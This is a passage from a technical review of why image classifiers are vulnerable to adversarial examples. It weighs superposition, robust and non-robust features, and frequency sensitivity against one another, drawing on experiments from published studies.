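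How much this helps an attacker depends on how crowded the features are. If *M* feature directions are spread evenly over *d* dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all *M*, including itself, sum to *M*/*d*. An attacker who can change the features by a total ℓ2 amount of ε can then raise one feature's reading by ε√(*M*/*d*), instead of the ε possible without overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 2.2 times as much. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε, the factor can reach about 21, because the many small overlaps add up directly. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same build-up across pixels, but here it occurs across features inside the network.

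### Superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first tested the connection in networks small enough for them to know every feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended their experiment. Each network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b) .$$

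ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Experimenters control superposition through sparsity, which is how often each input feature is zero. If features rarely occur together, overlapping directions do little harm and the network stores more features. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. They attacked the inputs with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was at most a tenth of the average input's.

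Networks with more superposition were easier to attack. For attacks built from the known weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Conversely, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one. But vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis infer that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

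Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* in the 2025 version). Each of *k* classes has its own input values, and the correct class is the one whose values have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into *m* hidden units with a matrix *Wₑ* and computes each class's score from its own direction *w*. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class, which is recomputed from the altered input.

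The best ℓ2 perturbation from class *j* to class *t* follows from the weights:

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_j) .$$

Each input value therefore changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, and it holds whether or not the features overlap.

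The control experiments are more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network enough hidden units for every class to have a direction at right angles to the others, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded. When they forced only one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. With two hidden units and an attack budget of 0.5, accuracy under attack fell from 100% with two classes to 99.4% with four, 62.9% with six and 24.9% with eight. Adding classes also adds class boundaries, so this last experiment isolates the effect of superposition less cleanly than the one that kept a single class at right angles.

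Superposition can also explain transfer. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, separately trained networks arranged the class directions differently. When the inputs were correlated, the networks learned similar arrangements, and the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. Two arrangements need not match exactly for perturbations to transfer, because rotating an arrangement leaves all the overlaps, and therefore the best perturbations of the input, unchanged.

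An independent replication in 2026 confirmed the main toy results. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack was 100% for two classes, 79.5% for four, 50.4% for six and 18.7% for eight. With five hidden units and ten classes, it was 70.5%. The original paper reported 87.2% because its released code lacked the random starting points and restarts that the paper describes. When the class directions were at right angles, attacks matched the formula almost perfectly but failed, which supports the survey's caution about the formula.

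Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that vulnerability always requires superposition. The 2025 version of their paper includes a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It represents each number by sine and cosine values stored at right angles, without superposition. PGD still fooled the network by disturbing those values, and none of the perturbations transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies.

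### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A layer with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct. They compared ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the autoencoders consistently reconstructed the more robust networks better. They describe the classifiers as ResNet-18 networks, but the layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, belong to the larger ResNet-50, so there is some doubt about which design they analysed.

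The robust feature hypothesis suggests another reason for the better reconstruction, although Gorton and Lewis can't think of one. A network that loses its non-robust features during adversarial training has fewer features to store, so its layers have less superposition. The lower superposition would then be a result of adversarial training and might not be what makes the network robust.

They also counted active features on 100,000 ordinary and 100,000 attacked images. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, as one would expect if attacks activate many interfering features. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, it rose only to 128. Part of the rise under PGD may come from applying the autoencoders to images unlike those they were trained on.

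Stevinson and colleagues deliberately created superposition in a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the 2025 version, they trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, then froze it and compressed its final layer to between 2 and 10 units before the ten class scores. The table gives percentages for ℓ∞ attacks, averaged over repeated training runs. The third and fourth columns show how much of its ordinary accuracy each network kept at two attack budgets, and the last shows how often attacks at the smaller budget transferred to another network of the same width.

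| Final units | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy kept, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy kept, ε = 0.05 | Transfer, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 61.7 | 4.9 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 67 | 69.6 | 6.7 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 76 | 77.0 | 9.3 | 40.2 |
| 10 | 81 | 81.8 | 10.5 | 42.1 |

Compression made the networks less robust and mostly increased transfer, as the toy model predicts. It also lowered ordinary accuracy, so more images probably lay close to a class boundary before any attack. The network with ten final units had enough dimensions to represent all ten classes at right angles, but it kept only 10.5% of its accuracy at the larger budget. Most of its vulnerability therefore came from outside the compressed layer. The source could be superposition in earlier layers, non-robust features or both, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these.

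The 2026 version uses a deeper vision transformer and adds the image datasets CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet. Stevinson and colleagues report that successful attacks have the structure their theory predicts, but present superposition as a complement to other explanations. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

### Do features and interference compete?

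The robust feature hypothesis is about which patterns in photographs predict the class, while superposition is about how a network stores the patterns it has learned. A network can store non-robust features in superposition and be vulnerable for both reasons, so the two explanations conflict only over how much of the vulnerability each accounts for.

Sceptics of superposition object that a network with more features gives an attacker more features to use, whether or not they overlap. The toy classifier partly answers this, since the attack could have changed the inputs of the class kept at right angles but did not. Sceptics also object that the usual measure of features per dimension adds up squared weights, even though doubling all the weights in many networks changes none of their answers. Defenders reply that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues use the same weights to compress and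 to reconstruct, so doubling them would spoil the reconstruction. The reply is correct for those networks, but the measure remains unsuitable for ordinary classifiers.

Sceptics also cite Huang and colleagues (2022), who found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size and performance. If narrow layers need more superposition, and superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, the narrow networks should have been less robust. Defenders answer that two networks with the same features and the same total number of units should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Sceptics reply that a narrow layer must still hold more information per unit if it passes on the same information about the image. The comparison cannot settle this disagreement unless someone measures superposition in these networks.

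Transfer between networks does not show that a perturbation acts through features of the data either. In the toy classifier, the sums always determine the correct class, and a successful attack does not change that class. The attack therefore exploits a fault in how the network stores features, yet such attacks transferred up to 98% of the time. The measure used by Crawford and colleagues would count these perturbations as using features of the data, because other networks respond to them. Their figures for CIFAR-10 may therefore include shared interference among the features.

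At larger budgets, ordinary attacks on networks with standard training seldom find bugs. This favours the feature explanation but also fits shared interference. The relabelling experiment better distinguishes the two explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from relabelled images because perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they do not test this. In the toy classifier, the best perturbation towards a class raises that class's own input values as well as those that interfere with it. With random labels, a new network could learn from this small amount of real evidence, much as it can from the leaked robust features that Goh measured.

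This explanation fails with fixed labels, because the robust features of the original class outweigh any such traces. If the rest of the perturbation only interfered with how the source network identifies cats, the new network would not learn to recognise ordinary cats. It does recognise many of them, so some of the added patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats and be weak enough that a small perturbation can create them. These patterns are useful, non-robust features. Interference may help an attacker exploit them, but it cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy on D_det without them.

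## Are non-robust features separate from robust ones, and do they hold beyond one task?

The success of networks trained on D_det does not show what their useful, non-robust features respond to. A faint pattern that indicates "dog" might be an accident of how people collected the photographs, such as a trace of image compression that is more common in the dog photographs. Or it might be a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In that case, robust and non-robust features would partly respond to the same things, and it would be hard to remove one group from an image without damaging the other.

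### Do the two kinds of feature overlap?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call a non-robust feature entangled if it responds to a small part of a pattern that robust features also detect. To look for such features, they combined two dataset constructions by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 networks on relabelled CIFAR-10 images, in which non-robust features predict the label, and tested them on robustified versions of the test images, in which ideally only robust features predict the label. If the two groups of features were unrelated, these networks would do no better than chance.

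Springer and colleagues trained one network on images with random targets. Because robust features can leak into such images, they trained another on images with fixed targets as a control. They robustified the test images with several source networks, which they had adversarially trained at different ℓ2 budgets (a budget of 0 means standard training). The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network tested | Original test images | Source budget 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
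|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1/2 | 86.5 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 70.5 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
| Random targets | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Fixed targets | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

With random targets, the network classified more than 21% of every robustified set correctly, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. The fixed-target network scored one to four points above chance on the sets from adversarially trained sources. Even these small margins are evidence of overlap between robust and non-robust features, because this network had learned to connect visible features with wrong classes and should have scored below 10% without any overlap. The evidence is stronger on the nine groups of ImageNet classes, where the fixed-target network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the same kinds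 of set and guessing would give 11.1%.

The overlap is only partial. On robustified images with a source budget of 1/2, the random-target network kept 36% of the advantage over guessing that it had on the original test images, while the standard network kept 70%. The robustified images therefore probably lacked some of the patterns that the random-target network had learned.

Another problem with the experiment is that the procedure for making robustified images can change features it doesn't target. The above-chance scores may therefore arise because changing a robust feature also changes non-robust ones that depend on the same pixels. That would be a form of entanglement, but it wouldn't require the non-robust feature to be a nose or a whisker. Springer and colleagues did not identify any particular pattern, so their suggestion that non-robust features are pieces of things people can see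 remains a conjecture.

They also asked whether networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the images built from another standard network's features, but 79.9% of those built from the features of a network with a budget of 1/16. Accuracy peaked at a budget of 1/32. They concluded that robust features are more universal, meaning that separately trained networks are more likely to learn them.

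The gap may also arise because an image built from a standard network's features, like an image in the control set, still looks like the unrelated photograph that the procedure started from. The network under test responds to that photograph too, which could lower its accuracy even if it shares the other network's features. A test with adversarial examples avoids this problem because the attacks on every source network start from the same photographs. Targeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2 seldom made networks of other designs predict the target class when the source was a standard network, but they succeeded far more often when the source had been adversarially trained at a budget of about 1/16.

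### Splitting a network's units into two groups

If the two kinds of feature overlap in images, they might still occupy different units of a network. Kim, Lee and Ro (2021), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to separate them there. An information bottleneck restricts how much information passes through a layer, here by adding noise, to find out what the network's answer depends on. The method works as follows:

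1. Adversarially train a network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), and freeze its weights.
2. Feed it an image and add random noise to each unit of the last convolutional layer, with a separate strength σₖ for each unit *k*.
3. Adjust the strengths by gradient descent to lower the loss below.
4. Call a unit robust if σₖ² ends up above a fixed threshold, and non-robust otherwise.
5. Set one group of units to zero and let the remaining layers classify the image from the other group.

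The loss in step 3 is

$$-\log p_y+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\Big[\frac{s_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}+\log\frac{\sigma_k^2}{s_k^2}-1\Big],$$

where *p_y* is the probability that the network gives the correct class despite the noise, *sₖ* is the natural variation of unit *k*, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is zero when the noise in every unit equals its natural variation, and it grows as they move apart. The threshold in step 4 is the largest *sₖ*² in the layer. Kim and his co-authors reason that a unit is robust if it can take a lot of noise without spoiling the answer. But a unit may also tolerate noise because the answer hardly depends on it, so this test differs from the formal definition of robustness.

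For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Images | All units | Robust units | Non-robust units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.73 | 99.87 | 34.82 |
| Attacked with PGD | 44.71 | 99.38 | 20.64 |

The method selects robust units using a loss that contains the correct class *y*, so it picks units that favour the right answer. A classifier would not have this information about a new image. This explains why the robust units alone seem to solve CIFAR-10, even under attack, although the whole network gets a fifth of the unaltered images wrong. The 99.87% therefore does not measure how accurate a classifier built on robust features would be.

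The same difficulty affects the main evidence that non-robust units cause the errors. When Kim and colleagues repeated the split on images that PGD had successfully attacked, the non-robust units alone predicted the network's wrong answer 93.43% of the time. But the procedure had already moved units that supported the correct class into the robust group, so we could expect the remaining units to reproduce the error.

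Their own attack gives a more useful comparison. It searches for a perturbation that fools the network and also strengthens the gradient of the loss through a chosen group of units. Targeting the non-robust units reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 79.7% to 27.4%, and targeting the robust units reduced it to 35.9%, which suggests that an attacker can exploit the robust units too. A wider network showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 17.1% and 28.9%. The split seems to rank units by fragility, and it depends on β, which the experimenter chooses. With β above 5, the units labeled non-robust were more accurate than the robust ones in some networks.

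Kim and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate each group of units. The images for the non-robust units often showed recognisable objects from the wrong class that the network had predicted. The researchers take this to contradict the view that non-robust features mean nothing to people. The result may not apply to standard networks, because adversarial training tends to make a network's units easier to interpret.

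### Do non-robust features help with other learning tasks?

In all the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10, both the source network and the new one learned to assign class labels, so the patterns they used might be useful for little else. Li and colleagues tested this possibility in 2023 with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

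They built a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 with the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, keeping the changes in the non-robust version within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They trained networks with each method on each version, then froze the networks, trained a linear classifier on their outputs, and tested it on ordinary images. To allow for differences between the methods, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on the original images. Across the three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust version was 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion.

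Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning, not "real" features. One could object that learning these patterns does little to help a network trained without labels. Filling in a hidden patch, for example, depends mostly on large shapes and colours, and a change of 0.5 spread over the whole image barely affects the result. A low score might only mean that the network did not learn the patterns, even if they were informative.

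Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks and trained all four methods on the resulting images. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
| Masked | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
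| Diffusion | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |

Non-robust features from contrastive learning gave a contrastive network 60.02% accuracy but a supervised network only 18.71%, even though supervised training favors any feature that predicts the labels. Networks that learn in different ways evidently pick up different non-robust features. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

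But the separation is incomplete. When Li and colleagues used the contrastive loss to generate attacks, classification accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. As they removed the parts of this loss that distinguish it from ordinary classification, accuracy under attack fell as low as 33.20%.

These results limit how far non-robust features carry over, but the features are still real in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition of usefulness does not depend on how a network learns. Li and colleagues also require a useful feature to help several kinds of learner. That is a reasonable standard for a feature that captures what an object is, but an attacker who wants to fool a supervised classifier only needs patterns that supervised classifiers use.

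Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, changed the task in another way. Their classifiers had to recognise drones and reject everything else, including kinds of object absent from training. Each had a small trainable classifier on top of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained the small classifier on 328 pictures of drones and 328 of birds, eagles and airliners. To build a non-robust training set, they gave every image a random label, "drone" or "not drone", and perturbed the image towards that label.

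When the frozen network was a MobileNetV3 or a ResNet18, new classifiers trained on these images almost perfectly predicted the labels of other images perturbed in the same way. With an EfficientNetB0, they did no better than chance. Lau and colleagues conclude that a one-class classifier can learn features that are neither robust nor useful.

Their perturbations were very large, though. The main results use ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, compared with about 0.016 for a budget of 4/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no feature can remain correlated with the class. At a budget of 4/255, the EfficientNetB0 classifier did perform better than chance.

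Success on other perturbed images shows that a classifier can detect the perturbation, which may have nothing to do with drones. On ordinary images, the classifiers trained with a budget of 0.5 performed at chance with every frozen network. The study is therefore weak evidence about the small changes that usually define non-robust features, but it illustrates that a frozen network may respond to fragile patterns irrelevant to a new task.

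### Medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether non-robust features exist in other kinds of image. It repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound scans. The perturbations came from 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

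All five networks trained on the perturbed images scored well above chance on ordinary ones. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it was 81.62%, close to the 83.68% of an adversarially trained network. Results were also well above chance with a budget of 8/255. Mouton and colleagues attribute the accuracy to non-robust features alone, but they used only random targets, so some of it may come from the leakage that Goh found in D_rand. Fixed targets would have been a stricter test. But the leakage would have to be much larger than Goh measured on CIFAR-10 to explain the 59% on PathMNIST.

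They also measured what a network loses without non-robust features. On PathMNIST, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the original test images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on test images altered by blur, noise or contrast changes. Adversarial training changes more than the choice of features, so these differences don't directly measure what non-robust features contribute. But they fit the results for networks trained on the relabelled images, which did little better than chance on the altered images in most of the collections.

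The medical results are compatible with the self-supervised learning results. Supervised classifiers can find useful non-robust features in very different kinds of images, while self-supervised networks may make little use of them.

### When non-robust features point to the wrong class

A feature that is useful on average can mislead on a particular image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such images among the 50,000 unaltered photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Both networks were right on the same 66.14% of the photographs, only the standard network was right on another 10.00%, and only the adversarially trained one was right on another 4.28%. They call these last 2,140 photographs jammed, and propose that non-robust features actively mislead the standard network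 on them.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues filtered fine detail out of the photographs and retested the standard network. Its accuracy on the jammed photographs rose from 0% to 31.8%. With the same filter, its accuracy on photographs that both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest also restored many correct answers.

Because of how the team chose the photographs, accuracy starts at 0% on the jammed ones and 100% on the others, so any change that unsettles the network's predictions can only raise the first figure and lower the second. Suppose some photographs are close calls between the correct class and one other, and each slight alteration gives either answer with equal chance. Of those the network gets wrong at first, about half will come out right after the next alteration, even though nothing was misleading the network.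 The standard network's average confidence was 0.517 on the jammed photographs and 0.661 on those that only it classified correctly, which is consistent with many of the jammed ones being close calls.

To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could train two standard networks from different random starting weights, collect the photographs that only one classifies correctly, and apply the same filter for the other. If the other network's accuracy recovered just as much, the effect would have little to do with robustness. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a control.

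Their next experiment combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the coarse content of a photograph that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it is aligned with the structure of the image it came from. But the coarse content came from photographs that were easy to recognise, and the detail may have been too weak to override it. Shifting a jammed photograph's fine detail by a few pixels relative to its own coarse content would test alignment more directly.

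Cropping only 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the jammed set and added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox because the misleading effect disappears from individual images but remains about equally common overall. This would be expected if many jammed photographs are near the class boundary, because a slight change moves some photographs across it in each direction. Which photographs are jammed also depends heavily on the network. The sets for different designs typically shared less than 15% of their combined members.

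Misleading non-robust features are nevertheless likely to exist, because the definition of usefulness allows a feature to point to the wrong class on some examples. They need not be a special kind of antagonistic feature. In the worked example, the average of 25 weak features is right 93.3% of the time, and feature 1, which is independent of that average, is right 95% of the time. On about 6.3% of examples, a classifier that follows the average is therefore wrong while one that follows feature 1 is right.

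### A matter of degree

Whether a useful feature counts as robust depends on the budget. In the table by Springer and colleagues, the network with a budget of 1/2 correctly classified only 18.2% of the images built from the features of the network with a budget of 1/16, whereas the standard network correctly classified 79.9%. Most of the features in those images are therefore robust to a change of 1/16 but too fragile for a network that must withstand 1/2. The features that looked most widely shared between networks would mostly count as non-robust at the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used.

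The robust feature hypothesis is compatible with this. It requires only that some useful features be fragile at a given perturbation budget, for a given dataset and learning method, and the result on D_det supports that for supervised networks on CIFAR-10. It does not require that an image be separable into a robust part and a non-robust part. If features overlap and differ in robustness by degrees, any procedure that keeps the robust ones will also keep some fragile ones, which may partly explain why networks trained on the robustified set lose most of their robustness at larger budgets.

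## Does a classifier use image detail that it does not need?

A standard formula divides an image exactly into coarse content and fine detail, whereas nobody can divide one cleanly into robust and non-robust features. Experimenters can use the formula to remove the fine detail from every training image, train a network on what is left, and compare it with a network trained on the full images. On CIFAR-10, standard networks depend heavily on fine detail that they could largely do without.

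### Spatial frequency and the cosine transform

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. It is low in a clear sky and high in fur or gravel, which change from pixel to pixel. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) compares an image with a fixed set of wave patterns to measure how much of each frequency the image contains.

Take a row of four pixels with the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The DCT multiplies the row by each of four patterns, value by value, and adds up the products:

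| Pattern | Values of the pattern | Result for this row |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Half a wave | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 0.08 |
| One wave | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One and a half waves | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | 0.18 |

The results are the row's coefficients. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the products returns the original row, so the transform loses nothing. Setting the last two coefficients to zero before this step gives 0.75, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65. This removes the rapid variation between neighbouring pixels and leaves only the average brightness and a slight decline along the row. The operation is called a low-pass filter because it lets only the low frequencies through.

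For a CIFAR-10 image, the patterns are products of a vertical and a horizontal wave. With *xᵢⱼ* for the value of one colour at row *i* and column *j*, both counted from 0 to 31, the coefficients are

$$X_{u,v}=a_u a_v\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{64}\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{64},$$

where *a*₀ = √(1/32) and every other *a* is 1/4. The numbers *u* and *v* also run from 0 to 31 and count the half-waves from top to bottom and from left to right. Each colour thus has a grid of 32 by 32 coefficients, with the coarsest pattern at the top left and the finest at the bottom right. The transform also preserves lengths. In the row of four pixels, filtering changed the values by a total ℓ2 distance of 0.18, which is the size of the coefficient that the filter removed. An ℓ2 budget therefore means the same for coefficients as for pixels.

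### Margins within one band of frequencies

To find out which frequencies a network uses, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how far an image has to move before the network's answer changes, if it may move only along certain patterns. For a classifier *F*, an image *x* and a set *S* of allowed directions, the margin is

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\ne F(x).$$

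For a linear classifier with weights *w* and no constant term, this margin is |*w*·*x*| / ‖*w_S*‖₂, where *w_S* is the part of the weights that lies within *S*. Suppose the score is 2*a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* is a low-frequency coefficient and *b* a high-frequency one, and an image has a score of 1. Lowering *a* alone by 0.5 brings the score to zero, but *b* alone would have to fall by 10. A small margin within a band of frequencies therefore means that the classifier's prediction depends on that band.

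Deep networks have no such formula, so the team used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. On CIFAR-10, they slid a window of 8 by 8 coefficients along the diagonal of the grid in steps of two, from the coarsest patterns to the finest, and measured the margins of 1,000 test images at each position. They let pixel values leave the normal range because they only needed to locate the boundary, so some of the margins are larger than any change possible within that range.

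In their artificial dataset, only one of 100 directions separates the classes. The method gave a trained network a median margin of 2.5 along that direction and 102 within three directions at right angles to it. (A boundary halfway between classes at +5 and −5 would be 5 away, so the classes were probably at +2.5 and −2.5 in practice.) Within three random directions the median was 27.9, because random directions usually have a small component along the informative one. On photographs, every set of random directions gave about the same margin. The DCT reveals differences only because its patterns happen to match how information is spread over real images.

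### Which frequencies do networks use?

On MNIST and ImageNet, networks had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies, so they relied mainly on coarse content. On CIFAR-10, the margins were nearly even across all frequencies. A DenseNet-121 network that classified 93.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly was about as sensitive to the finest detail as to broad shapes and colours. Other network designs showed similar patterns on each dataset.

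The pattern could come from the networks' design rather than the images. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the grid of coefficients, so that the coarsest pattern's value went to the finest and vice versa. The resulting images look like noise to a person, but they contain the same information and the distances between them are unchanged. Networks trained on them did almost as well on MNIST and lost about 1.4 to 2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, though its training stopped early. The margins on MNIST and ImageNet also reversed, with small ones now at high frequencies. The reversal was hard to see on CIFAR-10 because the margin curve is nearly flat, but it was visible in adversarially trained networks.

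The data therefore largely determine which frequencies a network uses, but not completely, because the swapped margins did not exactly mirror the originals and accuracy fell slightly. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity differently, by applying a Fourier transform (a relative of the DCT) to the gradient of a network with respect to its input. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the training method and architecture as well as the dataset.

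A frequency band can contain information about the class even when a network's margin in that band is large. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest-frequency quarter of the coefficients (14 by 14 out of 28 by 28) from MNIST images, and a ResNet-18 trained on the remaining detail correctly classified 98.71% of test digits filtered the same way. Yet networks trained on ordinary digits had hardly responded to the high frequencies. Networks can thus leave a useful feature unused when others suffice, which makes their behaviour on CIFAR-10 more surprising.

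In an earlier, simpler test, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*) added one wave pattern at a time, with an ℓ2 length of 4, to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate for each pattern. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This agrees with the small margins at high frequencies but seems to conflict with the equally small ones at the lowest. The tests measure different things, though, because DeepFool searches a band for the most damaging combination of patterns, whereas Yin and colleagues added the same fixed wave whatever the image or network. A network may tolerate a smooth change in brightness but still be vulnerable to a carefully chosen mixture of coarse patterns.

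### Training on filtered images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the fine detail from CIFAR-10 by keeping the 16 by 16 coefficients at the top left of each grid, a quarter of the total, and setting the rest to zero. The filtered images look almost the same as the originals to a person. A DenseNet-121 trained on them was nearly insensitive to high frequencies. In the highest band, 95% of test images had a margin above 5, ten times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

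Training the finished network for a few more passes on filtered images, with a small learning rate, also made it stop responding to high frequencies. It then classified 90.79% of the original test images correctly.

In *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report the percentage of test images classified correctly by three network designs, each trained on one version of CIFAR-10 and tested on both.

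| Network | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered, tested on originals | Trained on filtered, tested on filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39 | 61.40 | 85.16 | 84.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 46.99 | 85.47 | 84.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 27.45 | 89.67 | 88.51 |

Networks trained on the original images did badly on filtered images, but networks trained on filtered images did well on both kinds. The failure was worst in the network with the highest accuracy on original images, although three designs are too few to show a general pattern.

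Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show such failures on individual images. They used a Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, then selected eight test images for which a ResNet-18 classified both the original and the high-frequency part correctly. The high-frequency part is barely visible to a person. The network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original. These examples show that a network can rely on fine detail over the visible content, but they don't show how often it does so, because they were selected.

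### Why the failure goes in one direction

A linear classifier again makes the mechanism clear. Write its score as

$$f(x)=w_L\cdot x_L+w_H\cdot x_H+b,$$

where *x_L* holds the low-frequency coefficients and *x_H* the high-frequency ones. Each step of training changes a weight in proportion to the input that it multiplies. In filtered images *x_H* is always zero, so training never gives *w_H* a reason to grow. If *w_H* starts at zero it stays there, and the classifier gives the same answer with or without the fine detail.

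A classifier trained on the originals learns weights for both parts. Suppose that on a picture of a cat the coarse content contributes −0.2 and the fine detail 0.5. The total is positive, at 0.3, so the classifier correctly labels the picture "cat". Filtering removes the 0.5 and leaves −0.2, so the label becomes wrong even though filtering adds no misleading evidence.

Deep networks are not linear, but their margins suggest that they behave similarly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that a network trained on filtered images creates no class boundaries along high-frequency directions, so restoring the detail cannot move an image across a boundary. This explanation is only approximately right. A network that ignored the detail would score the same on filtered and original test images, but all three designs trained on filtered images scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on the originals.

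Losing useful evidence also does not fully explain DenseNet-121's fall to 27.45%. The coarse content is enough for nearly 90% accuracy, so a network that had learned to use it well should still classify many filtered images correctly. Either the network never learned to use the coarse content on its own, or it treats missing fine detail as evidence for some other class. Counting how often it chose each wrong class could help separate these possibilities, since in the second case many filtered images would get the same few labels.

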